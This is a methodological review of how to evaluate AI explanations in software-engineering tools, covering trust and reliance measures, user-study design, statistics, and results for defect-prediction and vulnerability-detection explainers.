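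Underreliance deserves as much attention as overreliance. Of the 22 studies, 13 measured overreliance and only eight measured underreliance. With a tool that finds security flaws, a developer who dismisses a true warning may do more harm than one who investigates a false alarm.

### Correctness and edits when the output is code

Raees and Papangelis note that these measures come mostly from tasks with fixed answers, and generated code often has no single right version. Researchers can assess such code by running tests that participants have not seen, or by having experts review it without knowing which condition it came from.

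The arithmetic changes too, because a developer who rejects a bad patch still has to write a good one. Suppose the 20 outputs were patches, and the developer repaired two-thirds of the bugs whose patches they rejected. Without explanations, the developer would accept 11 good patches and reject three good and three bad ones. They would then repair two bugs from each rejected group, ending with 11 + 2 + 2 = 15 correct fixes. With explanations, the developer would accept all 20 patches and end with 14 correct fixes.

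The acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that developers accept, is easy to log but hard to interpret. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Developers and projects with a record of accepting suggestions were more likely to accept the next one. Accepted suggestions also tended to have less code before them and to come from older versions of the code editor. A difference in acceptance rates between two teams could therefore come from their habits and software rather than from explanations.

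Developers also accept code that turns out to be wrong. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people, and 99.1% had at least once accepted AI-generated code that was later found to have a subtle bug. Only 25% said they read every line thoroughly before running it. People who reported reading more carefully were less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68). These are self-reports, but they are a good reason to test accepted code instead of counting acceptance as success.

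Researchers can also measure how much developers edit a suggestion by counting the lines or tokens that remain in the final version and those the developer adds. Few edits may mean that the suggestion was good or that nobody checked it, while many may mean that the explanation helped the developer find a mistake or that the developer prefers different variable names. The counts become informative when the researcher knows which lines needed changing. If a suggestion contains one planted bug, for example, the researcher can record whether the developer changed the faulty line and how many correct lines they rewrote.

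### Time and workload

Logged times are more reliable than developers' own estimates. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards estimated a saving of 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The slowdown is a poor guide to the much stronger tools of late 2026, but the gap between estimated and measured time is still a reason not to rely on questions such as "Did the explanation save you time?"

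Studies that measure time also need to measure correctness. The developer in the example who accepts every verdict could finish all 20 functions very quickly. A longer time is also ambiguous, since the developer may be checking the code more carefully or struggling with a confusing explanation. In the experiment on persuasive and narrative explanations, people were much slower with the most persuasive version, and their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Both measures were needed to show that the extra time brought no visible benefit.

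The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. After a task, participants rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The original method weights the ratings by asking participants which of each pair mattered more, but many researchers use an unweighted average. Physical demand hardly varies when people read code, so an average can hide a change in mental demand. Reporting the six ratings separately avoids this.

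A low score may mean that an explanation made a difficult function easier to understand, or that it led the developer to stop thinking about the function. Explanations that demand more thought can also backfire. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that some of their participants accepted the model's advice rather than make the effort to examine a demanding explanation.

### Trust, confidence and perceived usefulness

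Trust is an attitude, while following a model's advice is a behaviour. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) uses this distinction to justify measuring trust with a questionnaire and written answers instead of the acceptance rate. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) likewise treats acceptance as a possible complement to a questionnaire but not a replacement for it.

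How much people say they rely on an AI system is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In an experiment in Sun's thesis, the correlation between the two was 0.425, so stated reliance accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less reliance on the system, while people who used its explanations more tended to report more.

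Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies. Whether higher trust is good depends on the model. If a detector is right 70% of the time and developers already believe it is right 90% of the time, an explanation that raises their trust further makes their judgement of the tool less accurate.

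Confidence and ratings of usefulness can also rise when performance doesn't. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the model's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet they grew more confident. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, 57% of people found the AI's help useful when they saw only its answer and confidence, and 70% did when they also saw expert-written explanations, which showed the case for a second answer whenever the model was unsure. The rise was 16 points for book reviews and 18 for the law questions. None of these explanations significantly improved accuracy over the baseline.

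Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people prefer the explanations that help them most. Participants judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Overall accuracy was 68% with advice alone and 74% with explanations, with no significant difference between the two kinds. But when the advice was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredients. Even so, 63% of participants preferred the ingredient explanations, and most trusted that version more and found it more helpful.

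A separate group did a simplified task. They saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. The simplified task missed the difference in how well people caught errors, and it reversed the preference. Buçinca and colleagues think this is because predicting the AI's decision forces people to study its explanation, while people making a real decision can ignore it. A study that asks developers to predict which functions a detector will flag could mislead in the same way.

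Opinions are still useful because a developer who finds an explanation irritating may turn it off. Ratings can identify explanations that people won't use, but deciding which of the others to keep requires measuring how they affect developers' work.

### Trust and agreement in a code review experiment

Gao and colleagues measured trust, agreement and time in a code review experiment in which GPT-4o advised the participants, and the results differed by measure. The researchers chose nine pull requests (proposed code changes) from a public collection of Python algorithms. Each changed fewer than 55 lines, and the project had accepted four and rejected five.

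The researchers recruited the 34 participants online in May 2025, and all had programming experience. Sixteen described themselves as software engineers or developers and eight as students. Each person reviewed one easy, one medium and one hard change at each level of explanation. Partial explanations were the model's review comments, and full explanations added highlights and reasons inside the code. Participants wrote down why they accepted or rejected each change.

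After each set of three, they rated seven statements about trust from 1 to 5. One was "I like using the [system X] for decision making." Another was that the system is reliable enough to be correct all the time. A careful reviewer should disagree with that statement about any model. The researchers left out the scale's only negative statement, about being wary of the AI, because an earlier validation had found that the scale worked better without it.

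| Measure | Full explanation | Partial explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Agreement with the model | 79 of 102 (77%) | 91 of 102 (89%) | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| Average time per change | 166 seconds | 148 seconds | 164 seconds |

The level of explanation had a significant overall effect on both trust and agreement. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant pairwise differences were that participants trusted the system more with full explanations than with none, and agreed with it more often with partial explanations than with none. The data therefore do not establish that full explanations produce more trust than partial ones. An error in the random assignment of changes to conditions also makes the results less certain.

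Decision time did not differ significantly (p = 0.57), but individual decisions with full explanations took between 12 seconds and 19 minutes. With so much variation and only 34 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 20 seconds. Twelve seconds is hardly enough for a proper review, so some participants may have ignored both the code and the explanation.

Participants' written reasons give some idea of how they used the explanations. Most concerned the code itself, especially its readability and correctness. Participants mentioned the AI's recommendation 11 times when they saw full explanations, nine times when they saw partial ones and never when they saw none. All the comments that disagreed with the model's reasoning or expressed uncertainty about it came from the full-explanation condition. One participant thought the model's argument contradicted its recommendation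 to reject a change, and accepted the change.

Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give reviewers more to object to, and that the resulting disagreement may reflect better-informed trust. This is possible, but their experiment can't show it. The recommendations always matched the project's real decisions, so every override counted as an error, even a well-informed one. Those decisions are also an imperfect standard, because a project may reject sound code for other reasons, such as already having a similar function.

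Because no recommendation was wrong, the study measured *a* in the formula above but not *o*, and it cannot detect overreliance. Gao and colleagues propose a two-by-three design for a follow-up, which would combine the three levels of explanation with correct and deliberately flawed recommendations. Their existing results fill only the first row:

| Agreement when the recommendation is | No explanation | Partial explanation | Full explanation |
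|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67% | 89% | 77% |
| Flawed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Full explanations could be the better choice despite their lower figure in the first row if they greatly reduced agreement in the second. The reduction needed depends on how often the model is right. Suppose the 12-point gap between partial and full explanations is taken at face value. With a model that is right 80% of the time, full explanations would lower developers' overall accuracy by 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 points through correct recommendations. Only 20% of recommendations would be flawed, so full explanations would have to reduce overreliance by 9.6 / 0.2 = 48 points to offset that loss. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the required reduction would be 108 points, which is impossible because agreement cannot fall by more than 100 points.

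## Designing and analysing the user study

A study with both correct and flawed recommendations, like the follow-up that Gao and colleagues propose, needs enough decisions from participants on each type of recommendation. Few published studies have had enough participants for that. *A practical guide to controlled experiments of software engineering tools* (Ko, LaToza and Burnett, 2013) covers sample size and many other choices, based on a review of 345 tool evaluations from 2001 to 2011. Newer guidance also covers problems specific to AI, such as a model changing during a study.

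### Participants

Participants should resemble the people who will use the tool. In 62% of the evaluations that Ko and colleagues reviewed, the tool's inventors tried it themselves, although they knew how it worked and wanted it to succeed. Using students is a milder form of the same problem, but Ko and colleagues accept them if their skills match those of the intended users. A first-year student is a poor substitute for a security engineer, because an explanation about a missing length check may teach the student something the engineer already knows.

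Participants may also try to please the researcher. Ko and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were 2.5 times more likely to prefer a technology if they thought the interviewer had designed it, even when it was inferior. Researchers should therefore not reveal which version is theirs.

Online recruitment brings in more people but gives less control over who they are. Gao and colleagues recruited through Prolific and relied on self-reported programming experience. They paid $7 an hour, while the 2013 guide gives a median of $30 an hour for freelance Java developers, so the study probably attracted few experienced professionals. One participant finished the study, including nine code reviews, in 4 minutes and 10 seconds, but the researchers excluded nobody. A short skills test and a rule set in advance for excluding implausibly fast answers would help with both problems.

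### Tasks

Real bugs and warnings make a result more believable than invented ones, but they vary more in difficulty. Invented tasks are easier to control, but also easier to tailor to the tool. In a study of explanations, the main danger is choosing functions where the highlight happens to fall on the bug. Drawing cases at random from the model's output, with fixed numbers of right and wrong verdicts, is safer. Researchers should remove any functions that are too long for the session before looking at their explanations.

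A study can also confound tasks with conditions. In the plan for *The Prompt Triangle* (2026), 30 developers will add a feature, restructure code and implement an algorithm with AI, then fix a bug without it. The bug fix is the baseline for how much developers discuss requirements. If they discuss requirements less during the bug fix, the reason could be the missing assistant or that fixing a bug raises fewer questions about requirements. Swapping tasks between conditions, as the Vul-RAG study did, would separate the two effects.

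### Within-subjects or between-subjects

In a between-subjects design, one group sees explanations and another doesn't. In a within-subjects design, everyone works in both conditions, so each person's skill affects both sides of the comparison. This design usually needs fewer participants, but people may improve with practice or get tired, and their experience of the first condition may affect how they work in the second.

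Varying the order of tasks and conditions across participants helps separate a tool's effect from the effects of practice and fatigue. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) had 44 participants do one Java security task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. Four groups of 11 covered every combination of which task came first and whether Copilot was available for the first or the second. Everyone in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Use Case Model Generation from Software Requirements* (2025) worked by hand first and with a language model second. The researchers found a very large saving in time, but acknowledge that practice may have contributed to it.

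Varying the order does not remove carryover. Suppose developers judge 80% of functions correctly with explanations and 70% without. The half who see explanations first learn that the detector reacts to function names, and later score 75% without explanations. The average without explanations is then 72.5%, so the measured benefit shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. A between-subjects design is better if explanations are likely to teach people something lasting about the model.

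Software researchers often neglect these problems. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments in which people received the treatments in different orders. The median experiment had 21 participants, and most participants were students. Only two experiments included carryover in their statistical model, and only three had a break meant to let the first treatment's effect fade. All 67 came from papers that cite a set of guidelines on these problems, so other experiments probably handle them worse.

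### Training and piloting

Participants need to know how to read an explanation, for example whether a positive score means more or less risk. Ko and colleagues describe a debugging study in which pilot participants took too long to learn the tool on their own, so the researchers planned 30 minutes of training. The results then applied only to developers who had that training.

Only 11 of the 345 evaluations in the 2013 review mentioned a pilot. Gao and colleagues ran one with five people, whose times ranged from under five minutes to almost 51. Some participants seemed to review superficially, so the researchers added a box where participants had to justify each decision. Ko and colleagues advise discarding pilot data because the study is still changing at that stage.

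### Randomisation and the shuffling error

Gao and colleagues intended to pair sets of code changes with levels of explanation at random. Their software shuffled the sets by sorting them with the comparator `Math.random() - 0.5`, which returns a random answer each time the sort checks which of two sets comes first. This method produces some orders more often than others.

Insertion sort, a simple sorting method, shows why. Starting with A, B, C, it compares A with B and swaps them half the time. It then compares C with the item before it and leaves C last half the time, whereas a fair shuffle would leave C last only a third of the time.

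| Final order | Random comparator | Fair shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 25% | 16.7% |
| B, A, C | 25% | 16.7% |
| Each of the other four orders | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Browsers may use other sorting methods, which have different biases, but changing the method can't solve the problem. Each comparison is in effect a coin toss, so after a limited number of tosses, the probability of any order is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. That probability can't be exactly 1/6.

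The correct method is the Fisher–Yates shuffle. It starts at the last position, picks at random one of the items up to and including that position, and swaps it in. It then moves one position to the left and repeats:

```js
for (let i = a.length - 1; i > 0; i--) {
  const j = Math.floor(Math.random() * (i + 1));
  [a[i], a[j]] = [a[j], a[i]];
}
```

With three items, there are three choices at the first step and two at the second, which gives six equally likely results, one for each order. The `i + 1` is essential because choosing from the whole list at both steps would give nine equally likely paths, which can't be divided equally among six orders.

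The error paired some code changes too often with a particular level of explanation, so the reported differences between levels may partly reflect the code changes themselves. This bias is limited because each participant still reviewed one change of each difficulty at each level.

Even a fair shuffle leaves some imbalance in a small study. With 34 participants and three levels, a given change would appear at each level about 11 times on average, but 8 or 14 times would not be unusual. A fixed rotation guarantees nearly equal numbers, and the researcher then randomises only which rotation each person gets. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends randomising separately within groups with similar expertise and AI experience when a study has fewer than 500 people.

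### Time limits

The median laboratory study in the 2013 review lasted 110 minutes. Ko and colleagues estimate that this left 60 to 90 minutes for the tasks. A developer who spent three or four minutes on each function could judge about 20 in that time.

A badly chosen time limit can hide a real benefit. Suppose developers typically fix a bug in 15 minutes with an explanation and 25 minutes without one. Almost nobody in either condition will succeed within ten minutes, and almost everyone will within an hour. With either limit, the two conditions will have similar success rates, even though the explanation saves ten minutes. Researchers can use a pilot study to find a limit between these extremes.

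Average times are misleading if they leave out failed attempts, as they do in Xia and colleagues' study. Survival analysis avoids this by treating an unfinished task as one that takes longer than the time limit. Comparing medians also works if more than half the participants finish in each condition.

### How many people

Suppose a researcher wants to detect a rise in correct decisions from 70% to 80%. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the rise is real. For independent decisions, the number needed in each group is

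n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. But decisions by the same person are not independent, since a skilled developer tends to be right throughout. If each person makes *m* decisions with a within-person correlation of ρ, the researcher has to multiply *n* by the design effect:

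design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

With 20 decisions each, the study needs 290 × 2.9 / 20, or about 42 people per group. Other designs need different numbers:

| Design | People in total |
|---|---|
| Between-subjects, 20 decisions each | About 84 |
| Between-subjects, 40 decisions each | About 71 |
| Between-subjects, 20 decisions each, 0.5% significance threshold | About 143 |
| Within-subjects, 10 decisions in each condition | About 26 |

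Doubling the number of decisions each participant makes reduces the required sample only slightly, and even with unlimited decisions the study would need at least 29 people per group. A within-subjects design needs far fewer, but that estimate assumes no carryover and the same benefit for everyone. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the 0.5% threshold for new claims about the effects of AI. That threshold makes sense for a claim that many people will act on, but a team deciding whether to switch on a feature can reasonably accept weaker evidence.

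Typical samples are much smaller than most of these. The Vul-RAG study had six participants, the study of generated patches 12, Joshi's study of agent failures 20 and the code review experiment 34. If 34 people were split into two groups and made 20 decisions each, the study could reliably detect a rise from 70% only if it reached about 85%. With six people making five decisions in each condition, as in the Vul-RAG study, the difference would have to be almost 30 percentage points. Real benefits may be far smaller. Haag found that adding explanations to predictions produced an average gain of 0.09 standard deviations. To detect a gain of that size, a between-subjects study with one score per person would need more than 1,900 people in each group.

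Gao and colleagues calculated their sample size in advance, which is good practice, but they assumed a medium effect. With three evenly spaced conditions, that means a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the highest and lowest conditions. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for a gap of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate, which would require roughly two to four times as many people.

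The number of cases matters too. However many people review the same nine code changes, the study gives little evidence about other changes.

### Choosing the analysis

The right test depends mainly on how many results each person contributes.

| Data | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|
| One yes-or-no result per person, separate groups | Fisher's exact test |
| One yes-or-no result per person in each condition | Exact McNemar test, which uses only the people whose two results differ |
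| One score or time per person in each condition | Paired t-test, or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test if the differences are far from normally distributed |
| Many decisions per person on shared cases | Mixed-effects model |

Exact tests calculate probabilities directly instead of relying on an approximation that works only for larger samples. If nine of ten developers fix a bug with an explanation and five of another ten fix it without one, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.14. The 40-point gap is therefore not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level.

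A mixed-effects model allows for differences between people and between cases. For correct or incorrect decisions made in two periods, with *p* as the probability of a correct one, it could be

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ × explanation + β₂ × period + β₃ × sequence + person + case

"Explanation" is 1 when the developer sees an explanation and 0 otherwise, and its coefficient, β₁, is the effect of explanations. "Period" separates the first half of the session from the second, and "sequence" records which condition came first. The last two terms adjust for each developer's skill and each function's difficulty. To test whether the effect of explanations differs between right and wrong model outputs, the researcher adds an interaction between the explanation and the output's correctness. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many people as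 detecting a main effect.

Treating each person's repeated decisions as independent can produce false discoveries. In the between-subjects example with 42 people per group, each group makes 840 decisions, but these carry only as much information as 290 independent ones. A test that ignores this would give a significant result about 25% of the time when explanations do nothing, instead of the intended 5%.

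With only six participants, a mixed-effects model can't reliably estimate how much people differ, so it is better to calculate one score per person in each condition and use a paired or exact test. *Principled analysis of crossover designs* (2025) offers an alternative that relies on the random assignment instead of strong assumptions about how the data arise.

Testing many outcomes also makes false positives more likely. If explanations have no effect on ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues applied it when comparing pairs of conditions, but not when testing their seven trust statements separately. They reported significant differences for four statements. With a corrected threshold of 0.05/7, or about 0.007, the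 difference for the statement about liking to use the system for decisions (p = 0.0115) would no longer be significant, leaving three.

Results for small subgroups need even more caution. If a study has two security experts and both answer correctly, the paper can report 100% accuracy for them, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%.

### Preregistration and reporting

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should name one primary outcome, the sample size, the rules for excluding participants and the analysis. The researcher can still run unplanned analyses but has to label the results as exploratory. In a registered report, such as *The Prompt Triangle*, reviewers also assess the plan before data collection begins. *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment on how AI assistants affect the maintainability of code, was preregistered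 and used a published standard for experiments with people as its reporting checklist.

Studies of language models have to record more than older tool studies did. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) asks for the model's version and settings, the prompts and the interaction logs. It cites an attempt to repeat 18 studies that used OpenAI models and shared their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. For a study of explanations, the simplest precaution is to generate every output once, save it and show all participants the same text.

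Researchers should also check whether participants followed the rules, since someone in the group without explanations can easily ask an assistant in another window. The security study recorded participants' screens for this reason. Anyone who breaks the rules should stay in their assigned group for the main analysis, because the groups may no longer be comparable without them.

### What laboratory studies miss

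LaToza and Myers argue in *Designing Useful Tools for Developers* (2011) that a significant result in the laboratory does not establish that a tool is useful at work. The benefit also depends on how often developers face the problem. Saving 30 seconds 120 times a week saves as much time as saving an hour once a week. In a short session, participants may not have time to learn new ways of working with the tool, and accepting bad code has no consequences for them. The code in laboratory studies also tends to contain many real flaws, whereas developers at work may see mostly false alarms and stop opening the explanations after a week.

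Field deployment can show all this, but it makes causes harder to identify. If a team fixes bugs 10% faster after it adopts a tool, the bugs may have been easier or the developers may know the code better. Randomly showing or hiding the explanation for each warning would solve this. If developers remember what they learn from explanations, or share it with colleagues, randomising whole teams is better.

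Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners, who reported difficulties with randomised field studies such as models that change quickly and participants with very different experience of AI. METR (2026), whose earlier trial found that AI slowed experienced developers by 19%, estimated in a follow-up that developers from that trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. But some developers stayed out of the experiment and some tasks were left out, and METR believes the true saving among these could be much higher. A trial of explanations could be biased in the same way if developers who depend on them refuse to work without them.

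### A checklist for published studies

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who took part? | Students or the tool's inventors stand in for professionals, or the paper gives no job roles |
| How did the researchers choose the cases? | They picked cases that suit the tool, or included only correct model outputs |
| What did the comparison group see? | No prediction at all, so the result mixes the prediction's value with the explanation's |
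| Did each task appear equally often in each condition? | The paper doesn't give the counts, or one kind of task appears in only one condition |
| Did the order vary? | Everyone used the new tool last |
| How many people ran out of time? | Almost everyone failed, almost everyone succeeded, or average times leave out unfinished tasks |
| How many people were there, as opposed to decisions? | The analysis treats repeated decisions by one person as independent |
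| Which outcome did the researchers choose in advance? | Many outcomes, no correction and no preregistered plan |
| How large are the subgroups? | Percentages based on one or two people |
| How wide is the confidence interval? | The paper gives none, or treats "not significant" as proof of no effect |

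## Results for defect prediction, vulnerability detection and code search

Researchers have studied explanations for defect predictors more than explanations for vulnerability detectors or code search, but most practitioners in the defect-prediction studies gave only opinions. None of the ones covered here shows that explanations help people find defects faster or more often. In a few studies of vulnerability detection and code search, participants made decisions that could be marked right or wrong, and the results are mixed.

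### Practitioners' opinions of defect prediction

*Practitioners' Perceptions of the Goals and Visual Explanations of Defect Prediction Models* (Jiarpakdee, Tantithamthavorn and Grundy, 2021) surveyed 50 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, of whom half were developers and 42% were managers. The survey described three uses of a defect predictor: ranking risky files, showing which characteristics were associated with past defects, and explaining why the model flagged a particular file. Between 82% and 84% of respondents rated each use as useful, and 74% to 78% would consider adopting it. Respondents therefore valued explanations of individual predictions about as much as the ranking of risky files, but only 4% of the 96 defect-prediction papers reviewed in the study had tried to provide such explanations.

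Respondents also rated sample explanations based on data from Lucene, an open-source search library. The table gives the share who rated each one highly.

| Explanation | Usefulness | Insight | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 76% | 68% | 66% |
| BreakDown or SHAP | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| Anchor (an if-then rule) | 60% | 46% | 56% |

Several respondents found the LIME chart easy to understand, though one did not want to read ten charts for ten files. To keep the samples readable, the survey used only five of the 65 available measurements, so a real explanation could look more crowded. Jiarpakdee and colleagues gave respondents no code to inspect or defects to find, so their survey shows which explanations appeal to practitioners but not which ones improve their work.

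*A Formal Explainer for Just-In-Time Defect Predictions* introduces FoX, an explainer for commit-level predictors. Unlike LIME, FoX reasons formally about the model itself, so its explanations are provably correct and contain nothing superfluous. In a survey of 54 practitioners, 86% agreed that the approach was useful and 74% found it trustworthy. (No whole number out of 54 rounds to 86%, so that figure may leave out some answers or combine several questions.) Provable correctness is strong evidence of fidelity, but the survey measured only perceived usefulness and trust. The practitioners who preferred the merged explanations of Roy and colleagues were also giving opinions.

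Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Developer Beliefs*, compared developers' stated beliefs about defects with project data and found several notable discrepancies. They recommend starting with a survey of beliefs and then checking those beliefs against data. For explanations, the equivalent check is to have developers use them in a task.

### The spreadsheet experiment

For *Explaining Software Fault Predictions to Spreadsheet Users*, Mukhtar, Hofer and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 people with spreadsheet experience and divided them into four groups. Everyone saw the same real spreadsheet, in which a machine-learning tool had highlighted three faulty formulas, and had to describe what was wrong with each.

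The control group, a prediction-only baseline, saw only the tool's score for each cell, such as 80.92% suspicious. A second group also saw a bar chart of the three features that LIME ranked highest. A third group saw the same features as general sentences, and the last group read explanations that the researchers had written for these particular faults. Two judges scored each description from 0 to 2 without knowing which group it came from.

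| What the group saw | Average comprehension (0 to 2) | Usability rating (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 1.40 | 67.3 |
| Score and LIME bar chart | 1.12 | 68.0 |
| Score and LIME features as sentences | 1.58 | 79.5 |
| Score and researchers' own explanation | 1.83 | 82.3 |

When the researchers tested each cell separately, their own explanations did significantly better than the score alone on one of the three. The LIME sentences did not do significantly better than the score alone on any cell, although they beat the bar chart on the cell with the most complex fault. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that an automatically selected explanation improves on a prediction alone.

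The scoring also favoured the written explanations. One formula summed cells G8 to G30 when it should have included G31. An answer earned one point for stating that a reference was missing and two for naming G31. The LIME sentences for this cell mentioned that references to cells above or to the left might be missing, and the researchers' explanation named G31. A participant who didn't understand the formula could therefore earn one point by rephrasing the LIME sentences, or two by rephrasing the researchers' explanation. Mukhtar and colleagues checked for copied answers and found none, but participants who put the explanation into their own words would pass that check.

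The experiment can't show whether explanations help people find faults, because the tool had already highlighted every fault. The tool also raised no false alarms, so participants could not reject a wrong prediction or mistakenly change a correct formula. The researchers asked participants whether the explanations had made them quicker but did not report measured times.

The LIME chart was the most popular format in Jiarpakdee and colleagues' survey, but in this study the group that saw a LIME chart had the lowest comprehension, and some of its members misread the bars. That group still trusted the tool about as much as the people who read the sentences did. The two studies used different charts and different kinds of participants, so their results do not directly contradict each other. But a team that chooses an explanation by popularity could end up with one that its developers misunderstand.

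### Vulnerability detectors in developers' own projects

The earliest result for detectors inside the code editor comes from a preliminary experiment by Fu and others, with only six developers and a single bug. Developers took 10–15 minutes to find the cause of the vulnerability and repair it without an AI tool, and 3–4 minutes with one. The comparison covers the whole tool, including its prediction and suggested fix, rather than explanations alone.

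In *Closing the Gap*, Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic setting, watching 17 professional developers at Microsoft use the tool DeepVulGuard on projects they knew well. The developers had a median of 11 years' experience and used the tool for 28 minutes on average. CodeBERT, a small code model from 2020, flagged suspicious code. GPT-4 then checked whether the vulnerability was real and explained its answer, and the tool showed only the warnings GPT-4 confirmed.

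The explanation was therefore GPT-4's account of the code, not CodeBERT's reason for flagging it. The prompt also required GPT-4 to answer "yes" or "no" before explaining, so the explanation probably did not influence GPT-4's verdict either.

Developers gave direct feedback on 51 warnings and 24 suggested fixes. They considered about nine of the warnings (18%) and six of the fixes (25%) useful and free of significant problems. On a benchmark, 80% of the tool's warnings had been correct. In the study, 51% of the warnings resulted from missing context and another 31% from harmless patterns that the tool misread.

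Developers often did not read the explanations to the end. One said, "I usually read one or two lines and then I stopped there." Of their comments on the explanations, 35% were positive, 42% were complaints about length, and 11% were complaints that the text was too broad to be useful. Another 11% were about contradictions between an explanation and the fix that followed. In one case, the explanation warned against an insecure function that the fix then used.

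Some developers learned more from the fix than from the text. In 14% of comments on fixes, they said that comparing the old and new code helped them understand the cause of the problem. This suggests that a short, concrete code change can serve as an explanation if it is correct.

The developers also used other parts of the display in ways its designers had not fully anticipated:

- **Confidence scores:** In 44% of comments on the scores, developers described using them to rank warnings by importance. A score showed how sure the model was, not how serious the flaw was, so this ranking could put a trivial problem above a dangerous one. Another 39% of comments showed confusion about what the score meant.
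- **Highlights:** The tool underlined the exact tokens that the model had picked out, which sometimes began in the middle of a word. In 58% of comments on highlights, developers thought the marking looked incomplete, and one wondered whether it was on the wrong line. They preferred to see a whole line, variable or function call marked.

Developers dismissed many false alarms using knowledge the tool lacked. In one example, the tool warned that an attacker could control a web address and redirect users to a malicious site, but the developer knew the address came from an internal database that attackers could not change. The tool examined one function at a time, so a longer explanation based on the same code would not have revealed where the address came from.

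Steenhoek and colleagues had no control group, and the developers judged which warnings were useful. The study therefore describes how developers reacted to explanations but can't show whether the explanations improved their decisions. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) similarly criticizes earlier human studies of vulnerability repair as observational instead of controlled. The high rate of false alarms is also a poor guide to current tools, since both models are far weaker than those of December 2026. Developers' impatience with long text is less likely to have changed.

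### Explaining warnings from a static analyser

*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) is a newer study with known right answers and more than one condition. It tested SAFE, a plugin that uses a language model to explain warnings from static analysers. The analysers themselves check code against fixed rules without running it, and do not use machine learning. Security trainers evaluated an early version of SAFE in *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025), but that study did not test the plugin on the less experienced developers it was meant for.

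In a preliminary study, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots whether security warnings were real. Each person used both a GPT-4 prototype and Qodana, a commercial analyser with ordinary warning messages. Half used the prototype first, and the other half started with Qodana.

| Group | Accuracy with the first tool | Accuracy with the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people who started with the prototype | 52% (prototype) | 56% (Qodana) |
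| Ten people who started with Qodana | 24% (Qodana) | 30% (prototype) |

Across both groups, accuracy averaged 41% with the prototype and 40% with Qodana. If the study had ended after the first tool, the prototype would have appeared to raise accuracy by 28 points. In the second round, accuracy was 26 points higher with Qodana, so the group that started with the prototype did better than the other group in both rounds. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to the order of the tools, but that group may have contained more capable people.

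Participants still rated the prototype's explanations higher (4.24 against 3.45 on a six-point scale), and 13 of the 20 preferred it. They also found its explanations too long. The prototype sometimes described false alarms as real vulnerabilities, which is particularly risky when developers have to tell the two apart.

Johnson and colleagues then redesigned the plugin. The old version sends the model one prompt with the warning and a piece of code. In the new version, an agent must look up the analyser's rule and read the relevant code in the project before it writes anything. The new version shows a one-sentence summary and short sections first, with a longer explanation available on request. It also explains each step by which unsafe data reaches the vulnerable operation.

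Twenty-four people used both versions, in different orders and on different sets of five warnings, with 15 minutes for each set. Only ten were software developers, and 14 had never used a static analyser.

| Measure | Old explanations | New explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 46% | 53% | 0.59 |
| Average time per warning | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | 0.21 |
| Correct fixes proposed | 19% | 41% | 0.069 |
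| Usability (0 to 100) | 77.3 | 85.0 | 0.011 |

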